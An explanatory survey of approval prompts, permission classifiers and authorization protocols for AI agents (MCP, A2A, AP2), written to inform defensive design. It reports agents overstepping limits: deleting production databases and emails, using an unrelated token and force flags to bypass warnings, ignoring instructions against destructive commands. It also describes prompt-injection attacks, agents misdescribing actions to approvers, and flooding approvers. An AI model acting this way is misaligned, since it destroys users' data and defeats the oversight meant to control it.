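Command-line programs had flags like this long before MCP. A developer types --force to skip a warning, and the program proceeds as if a person has read it. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that when a warning blocks an automated run, the error message often names the flag that bypasses the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task uses that flag. In one case Madden cites, a request to change a single field ended with 87 dropped tables, because the project's settings pointed to the production database.

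Madden works for Prisma, whose database software had this problem, and his post promotes a new version. An earlier check, added in August 2025, makes Prisma's command-line program recognize popular coding agents and require explicit confirmation before a forced reset (Prisma, 2025). The new version has no reset command. In automated runs, its update command lists destructive changes and refuses to make them unless the -y flag is set. The flag now accepts only the listed changes, which limits the damage, but a model can still set it.

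Destructive commands don't always come with a warning. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database of a developer's personal project, hosted by Supabase. The developer had given it access to the live database. The AI Incident Database records that the agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command for comparing two versions of a database's structure, and gave the live database's address where the program expected a disposable one. Prisma's software wiped all 22 tables because, as Madden explains, it clears the disposable database on every run without asking. Whether the command destroys anything depends on an argument, as with execute_sql, though its name suggests that it only reads. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

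### Deletions by agents in everyday use

Incident reports are a biased sample because deletions that an approval prompt prevented are rarely reported. They can still show which safeguards were in place when one of them failed.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026), and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Dataconomy reports that the size of the main inbox triggered a technical process that removed her instruction. The process could do this because the instruction was only part of the conversation, and it would not have removed an approval step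 in OpenClaw's code.

Two months later, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and decided to delete a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request directly to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent ignored written instructions not to run destructive commands.

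Railway's API did not require confirmation before deleting a volume. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately, while people using the website had 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay works even if nobody reads a prompt, as long as someone notices the loss in time.

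Tool labels had no effect on this deletion because the agent used a general-purpose shell command and bypassed Railway's MCP server, which marks at least one of its deletion tools as destructive. Cursor can be set to ask for approval before running a command, but Crane doesn't mention in his account whether that setting was on. He wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

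*Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a list by the security company Adversa AI, includes a case in which Claude Code's permission system was active. In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak lost every file he owned on a Linux system. The permission system didn't detect that a command would expand into a deletion of the whole system, and Wolak approved it.

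## What happens when a person is asked to approve

Mike Wolak approved the command that erased his files, so showing someone a prompt doesn't guarantee a good decision. A prompt protects the user only if the user reads it, it shows what will happen, and the software then runs exactly that action. Researchers have studied the first two conditions with human participants, but they have tested the third almost entirely with software.

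### Whether people read the prompt

Browser makers faced a similar problem with security warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed responses to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's encryption certificate, the rate was a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome, Bitdefender reported. So people do heed warnings, but how often depends heavily on the design. The researchers also advised designers to limit the number of warnings, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

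Coding agents do the opposite and may ask dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But when Claude Code presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them. Many of those rejections may be about quality, not safety, but they suggest that people examine one substantial decision more carefully than a stream of small ones.

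Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to be supervising it instead of approving its actions in advance. Supervision works only if damage happens slowly enough for the user to stop it, and the damage to Summer Yue's inbox happened too fast.

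Some developers say they don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Among those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

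About three-quarters of respondents paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. If a host displayed a false readOnlyHint in its prompt, the person approving the request would therefore probably be less careful too.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The most common was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), which would cover most MCP calls. Among developers who thoroughly reviewed the agent's code, 61% still often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

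Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new files, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without careful review. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true rates of inattention could well be higher.

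### How many harmful requests people stop

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts.

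These numbers warrant caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer, and because the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. Still, the sample is large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

People did much better in a simulation described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action allowed 40% of these seven actions. The figure is about a third without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was so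 mild that nearly everyone allowed it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the test conditions differed. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, knew that supervising the agent was their job, and saw an unwanted action every two or three prompts. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and had to notice one dangerous command, written in code, among many ordinary ones. Daily use of a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's test.

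The earlier calculation of when a prompt is worth its cost assumed that people stop half of harmful calls (d = 0.5). With Anthropic's figure of 13.6%, a prompt saves about 3.4c instead of 12c when one tool in 100 is malicious, so asking is still worthwhile. The break-even point moves from one malicious tool in 1,250 to about one in 340. If people stop only 5% of harmful calls, as testers did late in a session, a prompt saves 1.2c when one tool in 100 is malicious, barely more than it costs.

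### When the prompt hides the outcome

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A person who reads every word of such a prompt can still approve the wrong thing. For instance, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

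Sometimes even a precise description of the next step isn't enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note makes the agent write the raw invoice rows to a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the agent may use the tool, and the file name is ordinary. The request doesn't show that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

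Tool annotations can't reveal it either, because the sending tool does what its label describes. The problem is in how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

The researchers designed an approval screen for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word at the top, then shows the exact tool, file and recipient. A sentence explains that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events that support this explanation. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to judge whether it is one.

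The sentence comes from a monitor that records the agent's calls and ignores the agent's own account of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor lists everything the agent used to make it as a source, even if the agent copied only part of the material. The file therefore stays linked to the raw rows when the agent renames or reformats them. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restrictions and classifies it as allowed, a violation or, if the record has gaps, unknown.

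To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval prompt, 20 to each. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
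| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two versions contained identical facts, and the consequence screen did better by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the new layout may not have helped. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either version.

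The more informative prompts also took about twice as long to read as the short one. That extra time is reasonable for an occasional payment or deletion but not for a hundred file edits. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one unsafe request a month.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small models, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 malicious runs without the block and in 13 with it. They completed 214 of 240 harmless tasks without the block and 206 with it. But when the monitor received incomplete records and blocked everything it couldn't classify, the agents completed 76.7% of harmless tasks. Such gaps are likely with MCP because the protocol doesn't require a server to report what it does internally.

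### Tying the approval to the action

Even a careful decision on a clear prompt is wasted if the software then runs something else. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, list seven properties that an approval needs if it is to hold against an agent that an attacker controls:

- Agent independence: nothing within the agent's reach can read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval.
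- Effect binding: the approval commits to one exact action, and only that action can run.
- Freshness and single use: the approval expires and allows at most one execution.
- Trusted rendering: trusted code builds the approval card from the call itself, apart from one marked box for the agent's explanation, and two different actions never produce the same card.
- Non-repudiation: an outsider can verify that the user's device signed that action.
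- Scope integrity: a reusable approval covers only calls that match what the user approved, except in fields that it explicitly leaves open within a limit.
- Flood resistance: an agent can't get its way by sending a large number of requests.

Their audit of ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents and their tool calls, implies that none has all seven.

They also built a system with these properties, a gateway that runs on a separate machine between the agent and its tools. With the notes server, it would work like this:

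1. The agent requests delete_note for "old draft".
2. The gateway stores the call in a standard form and computes a cryptographic fingerprint of it.
3. The gateway builds a card from the stored call, and the user's phone displays it.
4. The user approves, and a passkey on the phone signs the fingerprint.
5. The gateway runs the stored call.

If the agent now asks to delete "tax records 2025", the fingerprint differs and the user has to approve again. This is effect binding, which payment law already requires in a similar form. MCP recommends but does not require putting a fingerprint of the request into requestState for the same purpose. Codex CLI's remembered approvals lack this protection because they cover the tool whatever its arguments.

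Trusted rendering matters because an agent compromised by a prompt injection may describe its actions misleadingly. In one example, the user wants to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a second recipient. The agent's description omits that recipient, but an approval card built from the tool call shows both.

Kodathala and colleagues asked each of 15 language models to approve or refuse 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. With only the agent's description, the models refused 30% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. With the card, they refused 98% of the harmful requests and 16% of the harmless ones. Most of the refusals of harmless requests occurred because the test materials used a placeholder for the text of a message or file, and several models objected to sending a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate for harmless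 requests would be 2%.

No people took part in these tests, so the figures show only that the card contains enough information for a model that reads all of it. A tired person might still miss the extra recipient. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, adding the exact arguments reduced people's unsafe approvals only from 55.0% to 43.3%. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests depended on earlier steps, which arguments alone can't reveal, but the gap is still a reason not to expect 98% from people.

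The researchers simulated human approvers with assumed rates of inattention. When the approver believed any explanation from the agent that the card included, the attack succeeded 54% of the time, the same rate as without the card. Removing the explanation lowered this to 5%. Approving on a phone had no measurable advantage over a trusted prompt on the user's computer, but the tests never gave the attacker control of the computer's display. Flooding the approver with requests worked 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on how many the agent could send.

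Effect binding ensures that the server receives the call the user approved, but it does not ensure that an untrusted server does what the tool's name suggests.

### Asking less often

Letting each approval cover more calls can reduce fatigue. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that does this for MCP. It describes each call by where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. A user who approves a search for prices can extend the approval to the surrounding folder. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new one. Users can also set rules that no later approval overrides, such as a ban on sending strangers files from outside the project.

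On 984 recorded sequences of calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking the user and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had already approved. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 95.5% of such calls. In a small trial, 15 of 16 people preferred it to ordinary prompts. The design assumes that servers aren't malicious.

A careless click also does more harm when the approval is broad. In one simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, an "allow similar" option cut an attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver was fairly attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one click also covered later calls.

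Letting people set general rules in advance worked badly in Yan's study. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but 60% of the unwanted actions ran, compared with 40% for participants who reviewed each action.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so the rules themselves weren't too permissive. But they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also found no reliable time saving after counting the time spent setting up the rules, though setup would matter less over a longer period.

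### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. A fixed list and the user's own rules allow routine actions such as reading files, and a classifier reviews the rest. It first runs a quick check that leans toward blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders anything flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. As with an approval card built from the tool call, the agent's explanations can't sway the decision.

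The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the 1,053 testers and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to clean up a code change, for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

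Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex performs about as well in the company's own tests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted. It also refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering were included. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and OpenAI warns users not to treat it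 as a guarantee.

Under automatic approval, nobody decides on most actions, although only the user knows what they wanted. Anthropic itself recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Sending only the doubtful cases to a person still depends on that person's attention. Yan tested this arrangement with 44 participants. The model referred all seven unwanted actions to them, and they approved these actions 46% of the time.

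### Letting routine actions run in a sandbox

A sandbox removes more prompts than either of these methods because most of an agent's work can happen inside it. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the automated reviewer handled them and denied only seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

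A sandbox needs maintenance and limits what an agent can do. Somebody has to configure each new capability, and Anthropic notes that anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. If the sandbox blocks too much ordinary work, users disable it. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, a rule that permits almost anything.

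Several of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed also paid less attention to approval requests in a controlled environment, such as a sandbox. That is sensible when a command can reach only a disposable copy of a project, but it is a mistake when a call goes to a remote MCP server and acts on the user's real data outside the sandbox. Both kinds of request may appear in the same session, with prompts that look much the same.

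## Approval when one agent delegates to another

An approval prompt normally appears in the application where the user typed the request. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent may have no direct contact with the user, so it has to send its approval request back through the first.

Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent for a refundable flight to Lisbon on May 12 for less than $400. The travel agent gives the job to another company's booking agent. The booking agent finds a seat for $380 and calls charge_card, a tool on a payment server that requires confirmation before taking any money.

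### From the payment server to the user and back

The two agents communicate over Agent2Agent, or A2A, a protocol for giving tasks to other agents, and the booking agent uses the payment server over MCP. The card is already on file, so the server needs only a yes or no. The exchange might go like this:

1. The travel agent asks the booking agent for a flight to Lisbon on May 12 under $400, leaving out "refundable".
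2. The booking agent picks a nonrefundable fare and calls charge_card.
3. The payment server returns an elicitation: "Charge $380 to the card ending in 4444?"
4. The booking agent pauses its task and tells the travel agent that the booking needs payment approval.
5. The travel agent asks the user, "I found a flight within your budget. Shall I book it?"
6. The user answers yes.
7. The travel agent replies "Approved". The booking agent's software turns this into an accept with confirm set to true and repeats the call.
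8. The payment server charges the card.

The user has approved a ticket they would have refused. They knew the ticket had to be refundable, and the booking agent had information that it wasn't, but no message contained both facts. The booking agent also left out the exact price when it reworded the server's question in step 4.

The travel agent could also skip steps 5 and 6, reason that $380 is less than $400, and approve the payment itself. The payment server would receive the same accept response. Elicitation is then little safer than a confirm=true argument, because a model has supplied the answer.

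The risk is greater if a prompt injection has taken over the travel agent, because the question then goes back to the agent whose request it was meant to check. People can exploit the same weakness. Kodathala and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week security exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Someone other than the agent's owner had requested the reset, and that same person gave both answers.

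### How A2A pauses a task

A2A tracks each job as a task with a state, such as working, completed or failed. Two states pause the task. TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED means the agent needs more input, such as a seat preference. TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED means it needs authorization, which can be an access token or a person's approval of a destructive action. The payment question fits the second state better.

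To request authorization, the booking agent MUST put the task in this state and normally MUST attach a message explaining what it needs. The travel agent can then refuse, negotiate, supply the authorization or contact "another human, agent, or service". If the travel agent is itself working on an A2A task for a third agent, it can pause that task too and pass the request to that agent, but the protocol doesn't require the chain to end with a person.

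A2A labels every message from the client ROLE_USER, whether a person or a program wrote it. For the booking agent, the "user" is therefore the travel agent. BeeAI's documentation for an older protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, likened the protocol's pauses to having a human in the loop but stated explicitly that the client "does not need to be human".

When an agent that has been delegated a task asks a question, developers decide who or what answers it. Workato's *Resume a task* describes an A2A connector that can send the question to a person, for instance as a Jira ticket, or answer it from stored data if the workflow already has the information. Answering from stored data is sensible for a seat preference but not for a payment approval. The agent framework in AG2's *Advanced* passes the question to a developer-written function, which could show it to a person or return a fixed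 answer.

A2A's current draft also doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity and access tools for agents, quotes the relevant part of the draft. The draft does warn agents not to treat the paused state by itself as permission, or to assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task. The agent's developer, the credential issuer or an extension to the protocol has to supply the missing rules.

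An A2A request has no field that names the operation, so a program that enforces rules between two agents can't check it by name. When a travel agent delegates to a booking agent, the booking agent has to work out from ordinary text what the travel agent wants. The travel agent can't look up the booking agent's pending tool call, because A2A treats the other agent as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client receives a description of the agent, a task ID and the task's states, but not the agent's tools or plan.

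If the user changes their mind, the travel agent can cancel the task. But the booking agent may receive its credential through another channel and continue immediately, without waiting for another message. If the travel agent has no open connection to the booking agent, it may not learn in time that the payment has started.

### Asking through the Agent Client Protocol

The Agent Client Protocol connects an agent to the application its user works in, usually a coding agent to a code editor. If the travel agent ran behind such an application, it could use this protocol for steps 5 and 6. The agent sends a permission request to have the user allow or reject a particular tool call, and the application may answer it automatically from the user's settings. The agent uses elicitation to get other information from the user through a form or a web page, as in MCP.

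The designers based elicitation on MCP's version but changed several details that matter when an agent passes on someone else's question:

- The agent sends the question directly, not as a reply to a request, and can attach the ID of the tool call it concerns. The Agent Client Protocol proposal explains that this lets an agent redirect an MCP server's question to the user.
- The application must declare support for forms and web pages separately. An empty declaration means "forms only" in MCP but "neither" here, so an agent that forwards questions MUST NOT copy the application's declaration to the MCP server unchanged.
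- If the application can't display a form, it SHOULD return an error. It shouldn't report a decline or a cancel, since these would tell the agent that the user had made a choice.
- The agent MUST tie each question to the connection that received it and, if the user has logged in, to the user's verified identity.

The application must identify the agent that is asking. In the flight example, it would name the travel agent, although the question came from a payment server two steps further away. The tool call ID doesn't help much, because it refers to the travel agent's own call, not to charge_card.

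The protocol has more detailed rules for cancellation than A2A does. When the user stops work, the agent SHOULD cancel any open questions that no longer matter, and it SHOULD NOT use late answers to restart the work. But stopping the agent doesn't necessarily close a web page that is already open, so if the user stops the booking while a payment page is open, the payment may still go through.

### Signed mandates for purchases

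The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses reworded questions by having the user sign the purchase itself. Google launched it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2's central element is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorized. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases whether or not the user is present.

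With the user present, a flight purchase works as follows:

1. The airline signs a checkout that lists the ticket and its price.
2. The shopping agent, AP2's name for the agent that makes the purchase, sends the details to a "trusted surface". This is a screen controlled by ordinary program code, because AP2 forbids the use of a language model there.
3. The user reads the details and confirms, for example with a fingerprint.
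4. The trusted surface produces two signed mandates, one for the airline and one for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the airline's checkout.
5. The airline and the payment companies verify the mandates before they complete the sale.

This applies effect binding to a purchase. If the checkout includes the fare conditions, no agent can summarize "$380, nonrefundable" as "within your budget" on the trusted surface. AP2 leaves the checkout's contents to other protocols.

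If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, they first sign "open" mandates that set limits, such as the permitted merchants, the acceptable items and a budget. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable flight, it signs a "closed" mandate for that ticket with its own key and presents it with the open mandates. The recipient checks that the purchase is within the limits the user signed.

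Advance approval works only for conditions that software can check. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price more easily than whether a seat is "near" the stage. AP2's built-in limits for a checkout cover merchants and lists of specific items, so requiring an airline ticket to be refundable would need a new kind of limit or a list of acceptable tickets. If the airline's software doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat the limit as unmet. It can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase.

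The merchant can tell from the signatures whether the user or the agent approved the final purchase. How much a user's signature proves depends on who controls the key. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, the trusted surface signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts. In the other, the company that supplies the agent signs with its own key after its software obtains the user's consent. The merchant must then rely on the company's statement that a person agreed, which is stronger evidence than an agent's statement but not proof.

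Withdrawing a mandate is harder than signing one. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last one hour, but a request to buy when the price drops might need a mandate that lasts for weeks. The verification rules have no separate step to check whether the user has changed their mind.

Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's sample software, and its checks rejected every attempt to change the amount, redirect the payment or extend the user's limits. But they also found that the sample approval screen may show two different payees identically, and that a budget limits total spending only if the developer who installs AP2 keeps a running total. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until the previous one has been rejected, but an agent under an attacker's control may ignore this rule.

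AP2 doesn't yet cover the flight example as described, because its specification puts delegation from one shopping agent to another outside its scope. The booking agent can't use an open mandate that the user signed for the travel agent's key. The booking agent could find the flight and leave the checkout to the travel agent, but then the travel agent wouldn't be delegating the purchase.

The table compares the protocols on four questions.

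| Protocol | Who is the "user"? | Can the recipient tell a person's answer from an agent's? | Does the approval name the final action? | Can the user withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | The client, which may be an agent | No | Only in free text, if at all | The client can cancel the task, but the rules for revoking an approval are undefined |
| Agent Client Protocol | The person using the application | No, it relies on the application | A permission request names the agent's own tool call, not a later one | The agent can cancel an open question |
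| AP2, user present | The person who signs the purchase | Yes, if it trusts the signer | Yes | No separate step after signing |
| AP2, user absent | The person who signs the limits | Yes, the agent's key signs the purchase | No, only the limits | Mainly by letting it expire |

### Sending every question to the user

The simplest policy is for each agent to pass every question back until it reaches the user. This keeps the decision with the person who knows what they wanted, and it needs no new cryptography. It would work better if agents forwarded the server's question unchanged and the user's application displayed it beside the original request. In the flight example, the user would then have seen the price, though not that the ticket was nonrefundable, because the payment server didn't have that information.

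A chain of agents can also produce many more questions than a single agent, and people become less careful as prompts pile up. The IETF's *Agent-Human Interaction* (2026), an early discussion draft, describes how people may answer late, correct an earlier answer or hand the decision to someone else. If the software records all of this as one paused task, it is hard to tell who was responsible for what. A fare may also change before the user answers, so an approval should lapse if the price is different.

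### Setting narrower limits in advance

AP2's open mandates avoid the wait by having the user decide before the work starts. Several Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than finished standards, would extend this approach to chains of agents. An IETF draft on authorization across organizations would let each agent pass on some or all of its own permissions, but no others. The travel agent could then let the booking agent spend $400 on a flight, but not $500 and not on a hotel.

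Narrowing each permission doesn't by itself limit what the agents can do in total. If the travel agent delegates to two booking agents and lets each spend $400, they could spend $800 together. The IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026) addresses a similar problem by also defining what the whole group may do, including the maximum number of times it may use a service. Someone still has to count those uses across all the agents.

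Limits also depend on people setting them well and staying alert afterward. A mandate for one flight may well work better than the general rules that worked badly in Yan's study, because it is far more specific, but Yan didn't test that.

### Carrying a signed record

A signed record of who approved what travels with the request to the last server. In an example from AGNTCY, an engineer asks one agent to fix a slow checkout page, and that agent delegates to a specialist agent. The specialist needs to restart a payment service, so the request goes back to the engineer, who approves it. The proposed record names the engineer, both agents, the task, the permitted action and the service, and it expires. The server that performs the restart can check these details itself.

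AGNTCY can verify an agent's identity and stop a tool call for approval, but it does not issue such records yet. It also lacks a link between its approval step and A2A's paused state, and a way for an A2A request to name the operation. AGNTCY proposes that a named operation may only reduce what an agent is allowed to do. Otherwise, an agent could gain permissions by claiming them.

The engineer's original goal would remain ordinary text for people to read. A server can check that a restart matches the approved action, but not whether it is a good way to fix a slow page. In the flight example, a record that covers "pay $380 to this airline" would be valid even though the ticket breaks the user's condition.

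Current approval software is a poor starting point for such records. In their audit of ten agent runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. They could test whether eight approval mechanisms tied an approval to a specific action, and in four of them someone could change the action after it was approved. In five, restoring an earlier saved state let the same approval take effect twice. The strongest outside design they tested was Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, in which an approval covers the whole action, works only once, and can't come from a language model if the rules require a person.

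Other drafts cover parts of the system. One IETF draft would carry the user's identity along a chain of A2A calls, and the IETF's *AAP* (2026) would notify other organizations of a revoked permission within a fixed time. The time limit is needed because a server will keep accepting the old record until it receives notice of the revocation.

### Contacting the user directly

The payment server could also bypass both agents and ask the user itself, so that neither agent can reword the question. A2A allows an agent to message a person directly, and MCP's web-page mode can serve the same purpose if the link reaches the right person. In AP2, a bank or merchant can require an extra check on a trusted screen, such as the user's banking app. AGNTCY's approval step sends a notification to a registered device and waits for an answer.

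But the server needs a way to identify and contact the user. A payment server that the booking agent's company chose may have no account or phone number for the user. Even if it has them, a message from an unfamiliar company asking the user to approve $380 looks a lot like fraud. The user also needs enough detail to decide. AGNTCY describes its notification as showing the calling agent, the service it is calling and the tool, so a request to approve charge_card would leave out the price.

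AGNTCY argues that the person approving an action needs to see both the original goal and the exact action. The user's application has the goal, but only the last server has the exact action, so neither can write a complete approval prompt alone. For payments, it is probably safest to show the server's exact details next to the user's own words on a trusted screen.

### What is in use

Companies already ship the pausing mechanisms. The task states appear in the programming interface documented in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* and in Workato's and AG2's software. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* describes a gateway feature that obtains additional credentials during a task through OAuth, a common login standard. The feature supports A2A version 0.3.0, which predates the rules described above, introduced in version 1.0.

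AP2 has a published specification and working sample code, and its standardization has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards. The payment company Worldline covers AP2 in a page of its product documentation, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, but that doesn't show how many people buy things through AP2. A2A's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) would let agents use signed digital credentials when an A2A task pauses for authorization. Signed approvals that follow a task through several agents are still at the proposal stage, so a payment server at the end of such a chain usually has to trust the agent that called it.

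## Proposals for richer risk and data labels

The four MCP hints describe each tool separately, mostly in terms of what it changes. A host can't tell from them whether a tool returns private data. openWorldHint also covers both tools that bring in strangers' text and tools that send the user's data out. Developers have proposed new labels for tools, for the data that tools return, and for individual calls.

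### Three harmless tools and a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker can write
- a way to send data out

Suppose a user connects three tools from three different servers. read_note returns a private note, fetch_page returns the text of a web page, and post_comment adds a comment to a public project page. The first two are labeled read-only and the third is labeled non-destructive because it only adds content, so a host that asks for approval only before destructive calls never prompts the user. The user asks the agent to compare a web page with a note. The page contains hidden instructions to post the note as a comment, and the agent follows them, making the note public even though all three labels were accurate.

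Removing post_comment wouldn't fully solve the problem. The agent could put the note's text into the address of the next page it fetches, and Willison warns that any tool that can make a web request can leak data this way. The developer of read_note can't prevent this without knowing which other tools the user has connected. The risk therefore depends on the full set of tools in the session, as the Model Context Protocol blog also points out.

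A single server can supply all three capabilities. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could post an issue in a public GitHub project and have an agent copy data from the victim's private projects into the public one. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a version in which the planted text asks for a list of the project author's other projects and adds that the author doesn't care about privacy.

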